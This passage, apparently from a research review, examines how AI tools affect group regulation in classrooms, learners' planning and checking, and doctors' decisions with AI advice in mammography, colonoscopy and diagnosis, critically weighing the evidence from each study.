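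In the class using MIRACLE, average scores for planning rose from 26.4 to 28.4 and scores for monitoring from 24.5 to 28.4. In the class using the general assistant, monitoring hardly changed and planning fell from 25.8 to 24.2, a decline that accounts for nearly half of the difference in planning between the classes. Reflection also improved with MIRACLE, but not reliably more than in the other class, and scores for managing emotions showed no reliable change in either. Two raters scored the MIRACLE groups' designs much higher, with an average of 7.6 compared with 4.8 for the other groups, though the comparison included only 18 groups' designs.

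This is the most encouraging result for an agent, but it calls for some caution. The questionnaire analysis treats the children as 90 independent cases, although they worked in groups within two classes, and one good or bad lesson could have shifted a whole class's answers. The children also got ideas from the coordinator, which might have improved their designs without improving their regulation. Four of the paper's eight authors work for Cocorobo, the company behind the platform. Because both classes had an AI, the study can show that one kind beat another, but not that children regulated better than they would have without one.

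The interviews make the scores harder to interpret. One child recalled that the agent "said our progress wasn't particularly good" and that things improved once the group took its suggestions. Another described idle classmates who began to cooperate when they saw the lightbulb. In both accounts, the agent noticed the problem and the children responded. A child could therefore truthfully report that the group had monitored its progress better, even if none of the children had done the monitoring. Li and colleagues didn't test the groups again without MIRACLE, so the study doesn't show whether the children had learned to monitor their progress themselves.

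They also report that children valued the agent as an objective third party that unified decisions and reduced conflict. That is probably good for ten-year-olds with two hours to design a gift. But when group members have real reasons to disagree, an arbiter can end the disagreement before anyone has explained it. If an AI quickly reconciled the surgeon and the oncologist, they might never find out that they had understood the task differently.

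### One AI for the group, or one each?

In MIRACLE, the children called on the agents in a chatroom that the whole group could read. At work, people are more likely to each have their own AI and bring its output to the meeting. *How GenAI Mentor Configurations Shape Early Collaborative Dynamics* (Zha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in a Chinese middle school. Two classes of 13- and 14-year-olds, with the same teacher, began designing a "smart garden" with a mentor built on GPT-5. Each group in one class shared a single device and had to agree on what to ask, while every student in the other class had their own mentor. Unlike the agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this mentor could supply explanations, ideas and feedback on the work.

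The study is small. It reports 38 students, but also seven groups of three or four in each of two classes, which would require at least 42. It also labels the classes inconsistently, though the counts of remarks addressed to the AI (74 and 150) leave little doubt about which was which. The researchers coded the students', teacher's and AI's turns and compared the average group in each class.

Three differences were statistically significant. In groups that shared a mentor, 36 per cent of student turns were unrelated to the task, compared with 61 per cent where each student had their own. Students who shared a mentor also spent 24 per cent of their turns applying and analysing ideas, compared with 13 per cent for the others. They never turned to the teacher, while students with individual mentors sometimes did. However, the first two differences were only just significant, and with close to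 fifty categories in the codebook, two or three would be expected to reach significance by chance alone.

None of the three is about shared regulation. Across the whole session, the coders counted 230 instances of it in the class with shared mentors and 249 in the class with individual mentors, so students didn't obviously regulate together less when each had an AI. They may have regulated different things. Students with a shared mentor coordinated their next actions 44 times and set goals 15 times, compared with 22 and 6 for those with individual mentors, who discussed how to use their tools more often (49 times against 28). These are raw counts from seven groups per class, and none of the differences was reliable when the researchers compared groups.

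Beyond the totals, the order of events differed depending on whether students shared a mentor. After a shared mentor explained a concept, students tended to work out together what it meant. When each student had a mentor, they often reached a common understanding only after discovering that their answers didn't match. "What question did you enter?" one asked. Another admitted, "I just typed and paste from AI." Zha and colleagues call the first arrangement anchoring and the second repair, and they generally prefer anchoring. They also recommend individual access for exploring ideas, provided that someone helps the group combine them afterwards.

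Their preference for the shared mentor makes sense for keeping a class on task, but its value for judgement is less clear. Mismatched answers are a trigger for regulation, and the students with individual mentors got that trigger without having to seek it out. A group gathered around one screen sees one answer and no sign on the screen that there could be another. Sharing also did not stop students from copying the AI's output, which the coders recorded nine times in the class with shared mentors and six times in the other.

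### The AI's role and who sees its output

None of these studies shows that people stop regulating together when an AI joins. How much of the regulation they keep seems to depend on what the AI offers to do. Students went on negotiating strategy with an agent that only asked questions, whereas children with an agent that assessed their progress came to talk about it as a kind of supervisor. People seem ready to hand over such roles. In *Socially shared regulation of learning and artificial intelligence* (Kim, Detrick and colleagues, 2025), 30 university students who were shown storyboards of possible systems pictured AI in jobs that had belonged to teachers and classmates. The studies differ too much in participants' ages, tasks and measures to prove that asking questions is safer than assessing progress, and no experiment has yet given similar groups one kind of agent or the other and compared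 how they regulate.

Whether a group shares one AI or each member uses a separate one affects what the group can notice. A shared AI gives everyone the same output to discuss, and Zha and colleagues cite experimental work in which sharing one also reduced over-reliance on it. But if three people agree after reading the same output, their agreement adds little evidence that the output is correct. Separate AIs can expose differences, though three copies of the same system may well make the same mistake, and someone has to find time to compare their outputs.

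The specialists choosing the 78-year-old man's treatment might benefit most from comparing what they typed into the AI. The surgeon may have asked whether the patient is fit for an operation, and the oncologist which treatment would let him go on living at home. If both got sensible answers, the answers alone might look like a disagreement about medicine. Asking each other what question they entered would show them that they hadn't yet agreed on what they were deciding.

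## Does AI help weaken a learner's own planning and checking?

Shared regulation depends on members who can still plan and check for themselves. Researchers have mostly studied whether individual learners start leaving this work to an AI.

Researchers often describe reliance on AI help as cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to reduce the mental effort a task takes. A shopping list does this too, usually without harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "answer offloading", in which a learner asks an AI for the complete solution to a practice problem and so misses the practice. Learners could also offload the planning and checking around a task, which is harder to detect.

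### The experiment behind "metacognitive laziness"

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) coined the phrase "metacognitive laziness" in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* to describe learners who depend on an AI, leave planning and evaluation to it, and are less effective at connecting their reflections on their own work to the task.

In one experiment, 117 university students spent two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay in English, their second language, on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise. The four randomly assigned groups received different support only during that hour. Thirty-five students could consult ChatGPT 4.0, which already had the readings, the marking rubric and the student's essay, and which the researchers had restricted to giving advice. Another 25 chatted online with an experienced teacher of academic writing, 27 used checklist tools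 that gave feedback on matters such as grammar, academic style and copied wording, and 30 had no extra help.

The ChatGPT group's essays improved about two points more than those of each of the other three groups, including the one with the teacher. But the four groups did not differ reliably in how much they learned about AI in education or in how well they transferred that knowledge to questions about AI in healthcare. They also reported similar intrinsic motivation.

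The lack of extra knowledge is weaker evidence against ChatGPT than it seems, because the students had done most of their reading before the support began, and an hour spent polishing an essay was unlikely to teach them much more about the subject. No group did worse than the others on the tests. The gain in essay scores may have come partly from ChatGPT's own writing, since the researchers saw some students paste its example sentences into their work. A second essay written without help would have been more informative.

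### Laziness, or a different order of work?

Fan and colleagues studied how the students regulated their work by recording page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes, and sorting them into processes. For example, opening the rubric counted as orientation, and looking at the timer counted as monitoring. The table compares each supported group with the control group during the hour of revision.

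| Process | ChatGPT | Human expert | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation (consulting instructions and rubric) | More | More | More |
| Planning | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Monitoring | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Evaluation | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | More |
| Reading the source material | Less | Less | Similar |
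| Writing and organising | More | More | More |

The columns for ChatGPT and the human expert, a writing teacher, are identical, so these counts are not evidence that ChatGPT made students any lazier than the teacher did.

Fan and colleagues' evidence for laziness therefore comes mainly from the order in which students did things. Those with ChatGPT kept moving between the chatbot, their own writing and evaluation. Students without help more often moved between their writing and the readings or instructions, and those with the teacher moved more between instructions and evaluation. In ChatGPT's favour, students who had it were more likely than either of these groups to go from planning to reading, which Fan and colleagues interpret as more targeted reading. They highlight differences between groups of more than ten percentage points but report no test of whether these could be due to chance.

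The coding also treats the tools differently. Going from the essay to the checklist counted as evaluation, but any exchange with ChatGPT or the teacher counted as "other", even if the student had asked whether the essay met the rubric. The checklist group's lead in evaluation is therefore partly a product of the coding. The records could also overstate how much the ChatGPT group evaluated, because clicks can't show whether a student formed a judgement. A student who opens the rubric and takes nothing in still counts as having consulted it.

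The experiment shows that students reorganised their revision around ChatGPT. This is consistent with laziness, but also with sensible use of an adviser. Fan and colleagues write only that ChatGPT may "potentially trigger" laziness, and they acknowledge that they had no established measure of it. Others cite the work less cautiously. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), a review, cites the experiment as indicating that frequent use can foster metacognitive laziness, and again for the claim that offloading can stunt intrinsic motivation. The experiment didn't compare frequent with infrequent use, and it found no difference in motivation.

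### Better practice, worse exams

The evidence that AI can harm learning is much stronger in school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) let students use GPT-4 while they practised and then tested them without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum.

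One group used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and was designed to give hints instead of answers, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* explains. The table gives results relative to a control group that had only textbooks and notes.

| Tool | Practice, with the AI | Exam, without the AI |
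|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

These are relative changes, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, students who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

The hint-giving version, GPT Tutor, largely prevented the harm, but its users got no lasting benefit even though their practice scores more than doubled. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who had practised on their own did just as well in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked these students last, although they also did better in the exam than the GPT Base group.

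GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors are much better at mathematics. Their answers are more reliable, but the learner gets no more practice and may be more tempted to ask for the answer. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable sign that the model version changed the effect on learning, though the versions it discusses are ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

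A similar pattern may also exist outside experiments. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", based on records from the online mathematics program ALEKS. The changes it reports appeared only in problems that are easy to hand to an AI, grew over nearly three years and disappeared when students were supervised. The researchers couldn't see whether students were using AI, and the paper had not been peer reviewed, but it is hard to think of another cause that fits all three findings.

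An exam mark doesn't measure planning or checking directly. But a student with a weaker grasp of the method is less able to tell when a solution is wrong, whether it is a classmate's, a chatbot's or their own.

### Do learners notice that they have learned less?

Maier and colleagues report that the students in the Turkish experiment did not notice that their performance had declined. If that is typical, it matters more than the lost marks, because people who think they have learned something have no reason to change how they study.

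*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared what people thought they had understood with what they had learned. It tested 85 participants on two learning tasks, using either a standard chatbot or a system with modes designed to make people think. Those with the standard chatbot rated their understanding highly but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains, without a matching rise in frustration. A different mode, "future-self explanations", brought people's ratings closest to their actual understanding, though they had to work harder.

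A larger experiment found no such overconfidence. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic and then take a test without AI. People in every group underestimated their scores, including those who had practised without AI, and the size of the error did not differ reliably between groups.

These results may conflict less than they appear to, because rating your understanding of something an AI has just explained is different from estimating your score on a set of sums. A fluent explanation can make you feel you understand something before you have tried to use it, whereas doing sums yourself shows you where you get stuck. If this explains the difference, learners are most likely to overestimate their understanding when they have read a good answer but not yet attempted one. This remains a guess, because no experiment here compared the two kinds of judgement in the same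 people. The evidence does not establish that AI generally makes people overconfident.

### How can the average effect be positive?

In contrast to these warnings, a meta-analysis of 32 studies with 3,029 participants reports that AI has a large positive effect on self-regulated learning (Achuthan, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and learner autonomy*, *Frontiers in Education*). The effect size, Hedges' *g*, was 1.613, which is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Taken literally, this means that the average learner with AI regulated their learning better than about 95 per cent of those without it, which would be an extraordinary result for any teaching tool.

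That figure comes from only 11 of the 32 studies. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 3.09, so the true average could be anywhere from trivial to very large. Leaving out a single study can lower the estimate to 0.91, and two of the tests for publication bias suggested that studies with disappointing results may be missing.

The results also varied widely between studies. Achuthan estimates the variance between the studies' true effects at 6.13, which is a standard deviation of about 2.5 and larger than the average effect of 1.613. If the true effects followed a normal curve with that average and spread, about a quarter of them would be negative. This is only a rough model, and some of the spread probably comes from differences in measurement, but some tools could well do harm even though the average effect is positive.

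A smaller estimate, from ten studies of planning, monitoring and evaluation, is more believable. The average effect was 0.377, with fairly consistent results across studies, which means the average learner with AI would do better than about 65 per cent of those without it. The benefit was clearer for preparation before a task (0.474) than for reflection afterwards (0.277), while the effect during the task was too uncertain to support a conclusion. These results count against any simple claim that AI weakens planning.

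But Achuthan included only studies of AI intended to affect self-regulated or self-directed learning. These included chatbots that coach students in studying, dashboards that display their progress and systems that prompt them according to fixed rules, and most were not plain chatbots given to students for homework. Achuthan cites neither Fan and colleagues' experiment nor Bastani and colleagues'. AI can help students plan when it is built to make them do so, even though tools that give them answers leave them worse at mathematics.

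The studies also use different measures. Achuthan notes that researchers in this field rely mainly on learners' self-reports. A student who plans every essay with a chatbot can truthfully say that she now plans more, just as the children using MIRACLE could report better monitoring when an agent had done it for them. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, tested students after taking the AI away. Achuthan calls for more studies that follow learners after the support ends, which would show whether they had learned to plan or had only been helped to.

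Later results are also mixed. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared for class with generative AI had a more positive attitude to learning than those who prepared by reading. The two groups did not differ in self-regulation, and the readers designed better lessons. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports more encouraging results from a mentoring programme in which the AI focused on strategy and reflection and was not allowed to replace students' answers with its own.

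### Who produces the answer?

The best explanation for these differences is whether the AI supplies the answer or asks the learner to produce it. A learner who attempts a problem practises the method and finds out which step she can't do. She needs that information to monitor her learning, and reading a finished solution doesn't provide it. Long before chatbots, researchers studying help-seeking made a similar distinction between asking for just enough help to carry on and asking someone else to solve the problem.

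*Beyond Access* (2026) compared students in a statistics course who had guided help from a language model, unrestricted help or none. During practice, the guided group had no consistent advantage. On the last unassisted quiz, it scored 23 points higher than the group without AI and 16 points higher than the unrestricted group. On the final exam, it scored about 14 points higher than both. Only the 23-point gap was clearly larger than chance would produce, and even that estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 39 points. Students with unrestricted access did about as well on the final exam as those with no AI, so unrestricted access doesn't always harm learning as it did in Turkey.

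A chatbot's effect on learning may depend on how students use it. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) found that access to a language model had no overall effect on learning, though it widened the gap between students with low and high prior knowledge. Students who used the model to generate solutions tended to understand less, while those who asked for explanations tended to understand more. But students choose how to use a chatbot, and those who asked for solutions may already have been struggling, so these patterns can't establish that the type of use caused the difference in understanding.

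Maier and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by trying to change what learners asked for. Their assistant offered guidance on how to approach each problem and gave the full solution only on request. Between problems, some learners saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on their understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full solution.

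The points had no detectable effect. The feedback roughly halved the odds that learners asked for a complete answer and raised the odds of success in the later test by about half. For example, a learner who would have asked for the complete answer to half the problems would instead ask for it on about a third, and one who would have got half the test right would get about 60 per cent. Learners seem to have needed to be told what they were giving up more than they needed an incentive.

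That approach avoids some drawbacks of withholding answers. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that restrictions can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more, and that students bypass them when an unrestricted chatbot is available. Hints can also give away the answer. In older tutoring programs, students who kept clicking for hints until the solution appeared tended to learn less. With feedback, learners could still ask but did so less often. However, the software counted their requests for them, and the test covered only fractions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would monitor their own reliance once the feedback stopped.

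Hints that leave the calculation to the learner may still take over the planning. Learners in this experiment could ask how to approach a problem and still earn full points, because they were practising arithmetic. But choosing an approach is part of planning, and a learner who always asks for one gets little practice at it. Similarly, the lightest help from Hou and colleagues' programming tutor named the decision that the learner had overlooked.

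Recognising what has to be decided is a large part of the skill a junior doctor is learning. Suppose an AI withholds its recommendation for the 78-year-old man and asks her, "How would he manage a stoma at home?" She has to work out the answer herself, which is better practice than reading a recommendation for surgery. But the AI chose the question, so she may not think to ask it about the next patient.

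## When does AI advice improve an expert's decision, and when does it replace it?

Hospitals have a specialist check the AI's advice because she has skills that a junior doctor is still learning, and she should notice when the AI is wrong. She also has to recognise when it is right, because in a yes-or-no decision, rejecting correct advice means choosing the wrong answer.

### How many of the AI's errors do people have to catch?

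Suppose a radiologist sees an AI's answer and then decides whether a scan shows a tumour. She can end up right in two ways: the AI is right and she follows it, or the AI is wrong and she overrides it. Adding the two gives

joint accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·o

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its correct advice that she follows, and *o* is the share of its wrong advice that she overrides.

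Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a radiologist follows 95 per cent of its correct advice. Over 1,000 scans, the AI alone makes 100 mistakes. The radiologist adds 45 mistakes by rejecting 5 per cent of its 900 correct answers, so she has to catch more than 45 of the AI's mistakes for their joint accuracy to exceed the AI's. If she catches 20, joint accuracy is 87.5 per cent, and the patients would have been better off with the AI alone. If she catches 60, it is 91.5 per cent.

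In general, people beat the AI only if *o* is greater than *a*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*). The table shows how quickly that threshold rises as *a* increases for someone who follows 95 per cent of correct advice.

| AI's accuracy | Share of its errors people must exceed to beat it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

In the last row, the radiologist would make about 50 new mistakes in 1,000 scans and could correct at most 10. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she has to be warier of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If she rejected 5 per cent of advice at random from the AI that is 90 per cent accurate, joint accuracy would fall to 86 per cent.

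The specialists in the four-minute meeting passed on whatever the AI recommended, so *c* is 1, *o* is 0, and their joint accuracy equals the AI's own accuracy, *a*.

The formula gives every mistake the same weight, which is a serious limitation in screening. Fewer than one woman in a hundred at a breast screening has cancer, so software that never reported any would be over 99 per cent accurate but miss every case. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, separately from specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared. The formula also requires a right answer to compare decisions with, so it can't score the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for the 78-year-old man.

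### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with an AI outperformed people without one by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, so on average there was no complementarity. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, most of the experiments used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and they predate today's language models.

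*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 analysis from the same group, finds much the same with far more data. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70 per cent of those without. Only 171 of the results also included a test of the AI by itself, and in these the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The 2024 shortfall was smaller but falls within this estimate's margin of error (0.18 to 0.52), so the shortfall may not have grown.

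So more than nine in ten of the results can't show whether the people added anything to the AI. The comparison with the better partner is also slightly biased against the human-AI combination, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. Individual experiments differ so much that the average is a poor predictor for any particular job.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task helps to explain the differences. In the 2024 data, the combination tended to beat both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because, under the formula, people must catch a larger share of errors when the AI is more accurate, and people who are worse than the AI at a task will probably find its errors harder to see.

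The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 figures. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. In the ten studies that did give this feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without feedback, they tended to fall short by 0.17. When the AI also explained its answers, the differences grew to 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it.

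This is tentative, because none of the studies compared people who were given feedback with people who weren't, and the figure of 0.30 rests on only 24 results. But it makes sense that an explanation would make people trust an answer whether or not it is right, and that they would need to see some outcomes before they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Doctors may wait years to see outcomes, as the specialists treating the 78-year-old man would.

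### Where AI helps doctors find more

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other method, software sorted the mammograms into those to be read by one radiologist and those to be read by two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

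*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women. The radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI.

An AI system could find more cancers without benefiting patients if the extra ones were harmless and it still missed the dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, meaning those that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial aimed to show that the AI group had at most 20 per cent more interval cancers, and it narrowly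 succeeded, with a plausible range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that finding the extra cancers is a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show whether the panel is right.

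MASAI shows that radiologists with this AI did better than pairs of radiologists without it. It doesn't show complementarity, because no group of women was screened by the AI alone. Some of the gain may also have come from assigning second radiologists to the scans that most needed them, rather than from the AI's advice. Many women lost a second human reader with no sign that they were worse off, which challenges the view that people must keep every check for themselves.

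Colonoscopy trials had similar results. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while software marks possible ones on the screen. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent. The extra adenomas found in the first trial were mostly smaller than a centimetre, and neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer of them got cancer.

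The benefit may also be smaller in everyday use. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, compared 17,604 colonoscopies at one Chinese hospital before and after it installed such software. Adenoma detection rose only from 27.3 to 29.5 per cent, with no gain for the advanced adenomas that matter most. The improvement was among experienced doctors. Other things could have changed at the hospital over those months, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but it counts against the idea that the software mainly helps beginners.

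### Good advice that doctors didn't use

Diagnosing from a patient's history is a different kind of task because the doctor has to work out what could explain the whole history. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. Raters who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

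Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access weren't reliably faster either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the others.

If the scores are treated as accuracy, which is only a rough approximation, the formula gives an upper limit on how much of GPT-4's good advice these doctors used. If everything they got right had come from GPT-4, a joint score of 76 out of a possible 92 would mean that they used 83 per cent of it. The real figure must be lower, since they knew plenty themselves. They kept their own judgement and lost most of the model's advantage, which is the reverse of displacement.

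Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't measure any of these. The trial was also small, so its results are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. The cases were already written up, so the model didn't have to get the history from a patient.

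Sánchez found no other randomised comparison of this kind, but later ones exist. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, mention a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' handling of patient care tasks when case information arrived in stages. They also cite recent evidence that benefits may depend more on training doctors to use AI, or on building collaboration into the work, than on access to a model.

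In one experiment, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without.

This result is better than Goh and colleagues', but it was easier to achieve because the doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up. The cases were deliberately hard, and the researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. A doctor could also get credit for adding the AI's suggestion as a third diagnosis without judging whether it was likely. When only the first diagnosis counted, the rate rose from 47.8 to 57 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

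### Bad advice that doctors followed

Researchers who study how experts respond to wrong AI advice usually have to introduce the errors on purpose or collect cases where the AI was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

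The table gives the share of mammograms in that second set that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column is calculated from the other two columns using the formula, with *a* at 70 per cent because 28 of the 40 suggestions were right.

| Radiologists' experience | Advice right | Advice wrong | Overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
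| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but little when it was right. Even so, only the most experienced group outperformed the advice itself, by one point.

The experiment's conditions were artificial. The advice didn't come from an AI, nearly a third of it was wrong (far more than a hospital would tolerate), and no patient depended on the outcome. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it also can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms unaided. It shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

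An AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten NHS screening readers, most with many years of experience, as they read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent (about ten cancers) without AI to 39 per cent (five or six) with it.

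On the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. It would be expected to fall if they simply obeyed the AI's prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked unaided, but only two did so after the AI had marked three areas with suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them.

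The order of the two rounds could also explain the result. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so if they had become more reluctant to recall patients by then, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. The test set also differed greatly from ordinary screening, because two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI had missed a third of those. The fall from 71 to 39 is a warning that deserves a larger study, but with ten readers it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the AI's effect.

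A separate study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that AI support made radiologists more accurate. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right area, but if the cancer is elsewhere, it could lead to the misses that Taib and colleagues found.

Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and assessing its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Scores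 averaged 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, an adjusted difference of 14 points. About 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. Whether it helped is unknown, because everyone in the trial had received it. Everyone also had AI advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A physician who ignored the altered recommendations and worked alone might still have scored below a colleague who had correct ones. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a doctor would normally encounter.

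A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich and colleagues had their assistant generate suggestions even in consultations where the doctor couldn't see them. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations, and doctors who hadn't seen it did so in 38.8 per cent. Doctors and the software evidently make similar mistakes on hard cases. The 17-point difference is therefore a fairer measure of the AI's influence than the 55.8 per cent, though it could be due to chance in an experiment of this size.

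Other evidence suggests the problem has limits. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms only about a third of the time. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when attributed to a human expert as when attributed to an AI. A confident surgeon might sway the meeting as much as the software, though colleagues can ask her, unlike the software, to explain her reasoning.

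*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied real clinics where a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist, and tested whether doctors copied its assessments. The researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the AI's assessments. This is only partly reassuring, because if the chatbot reached the same conclusions the doctors would have reached alone, their notes would look the same even if they had stopped thinking for themselves. And if the notes didn't change, they don't show that the chatbot improved the doctors' decisions.

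### Does advice help when it is cheap to check?

Sánchez suggests why doctors gained from AI in screening and colonoscopy but not in Goh and colleagues' trial. A doctor can look at a spot that software has marked on an image and decide within seconds, but when a language model offers a diagnosis in fluent prose, she has to do much the same reasoning as she would without it. On this view, advice helps experts when checking it takes less effort than redoing the work. Sánchez calls this an untested hypothesis.

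This explanation fits several of the other results. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study received a rating for the whole mammogram, and checking a rating means reading the mammogram again. When an AI flags nothing, checking it takes just as much work, because a reader has to search the whole image to confirm that there is nothing to find. This could explain why the readers in the eye-tracking study coped well with false alarms but badly with missed cancers, although the order of the rounds may be responsible instead.

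A similar argument applies to programming, where running code usually takes less effort than writing it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research on 4,867 software developers who completed 26 per cent more tasks with AI, with the biggest gains among juniors. But finishing more tasks doesn't show that the developers checked the code well, and code that passes its tests can still have faults that nobody thought to test for.

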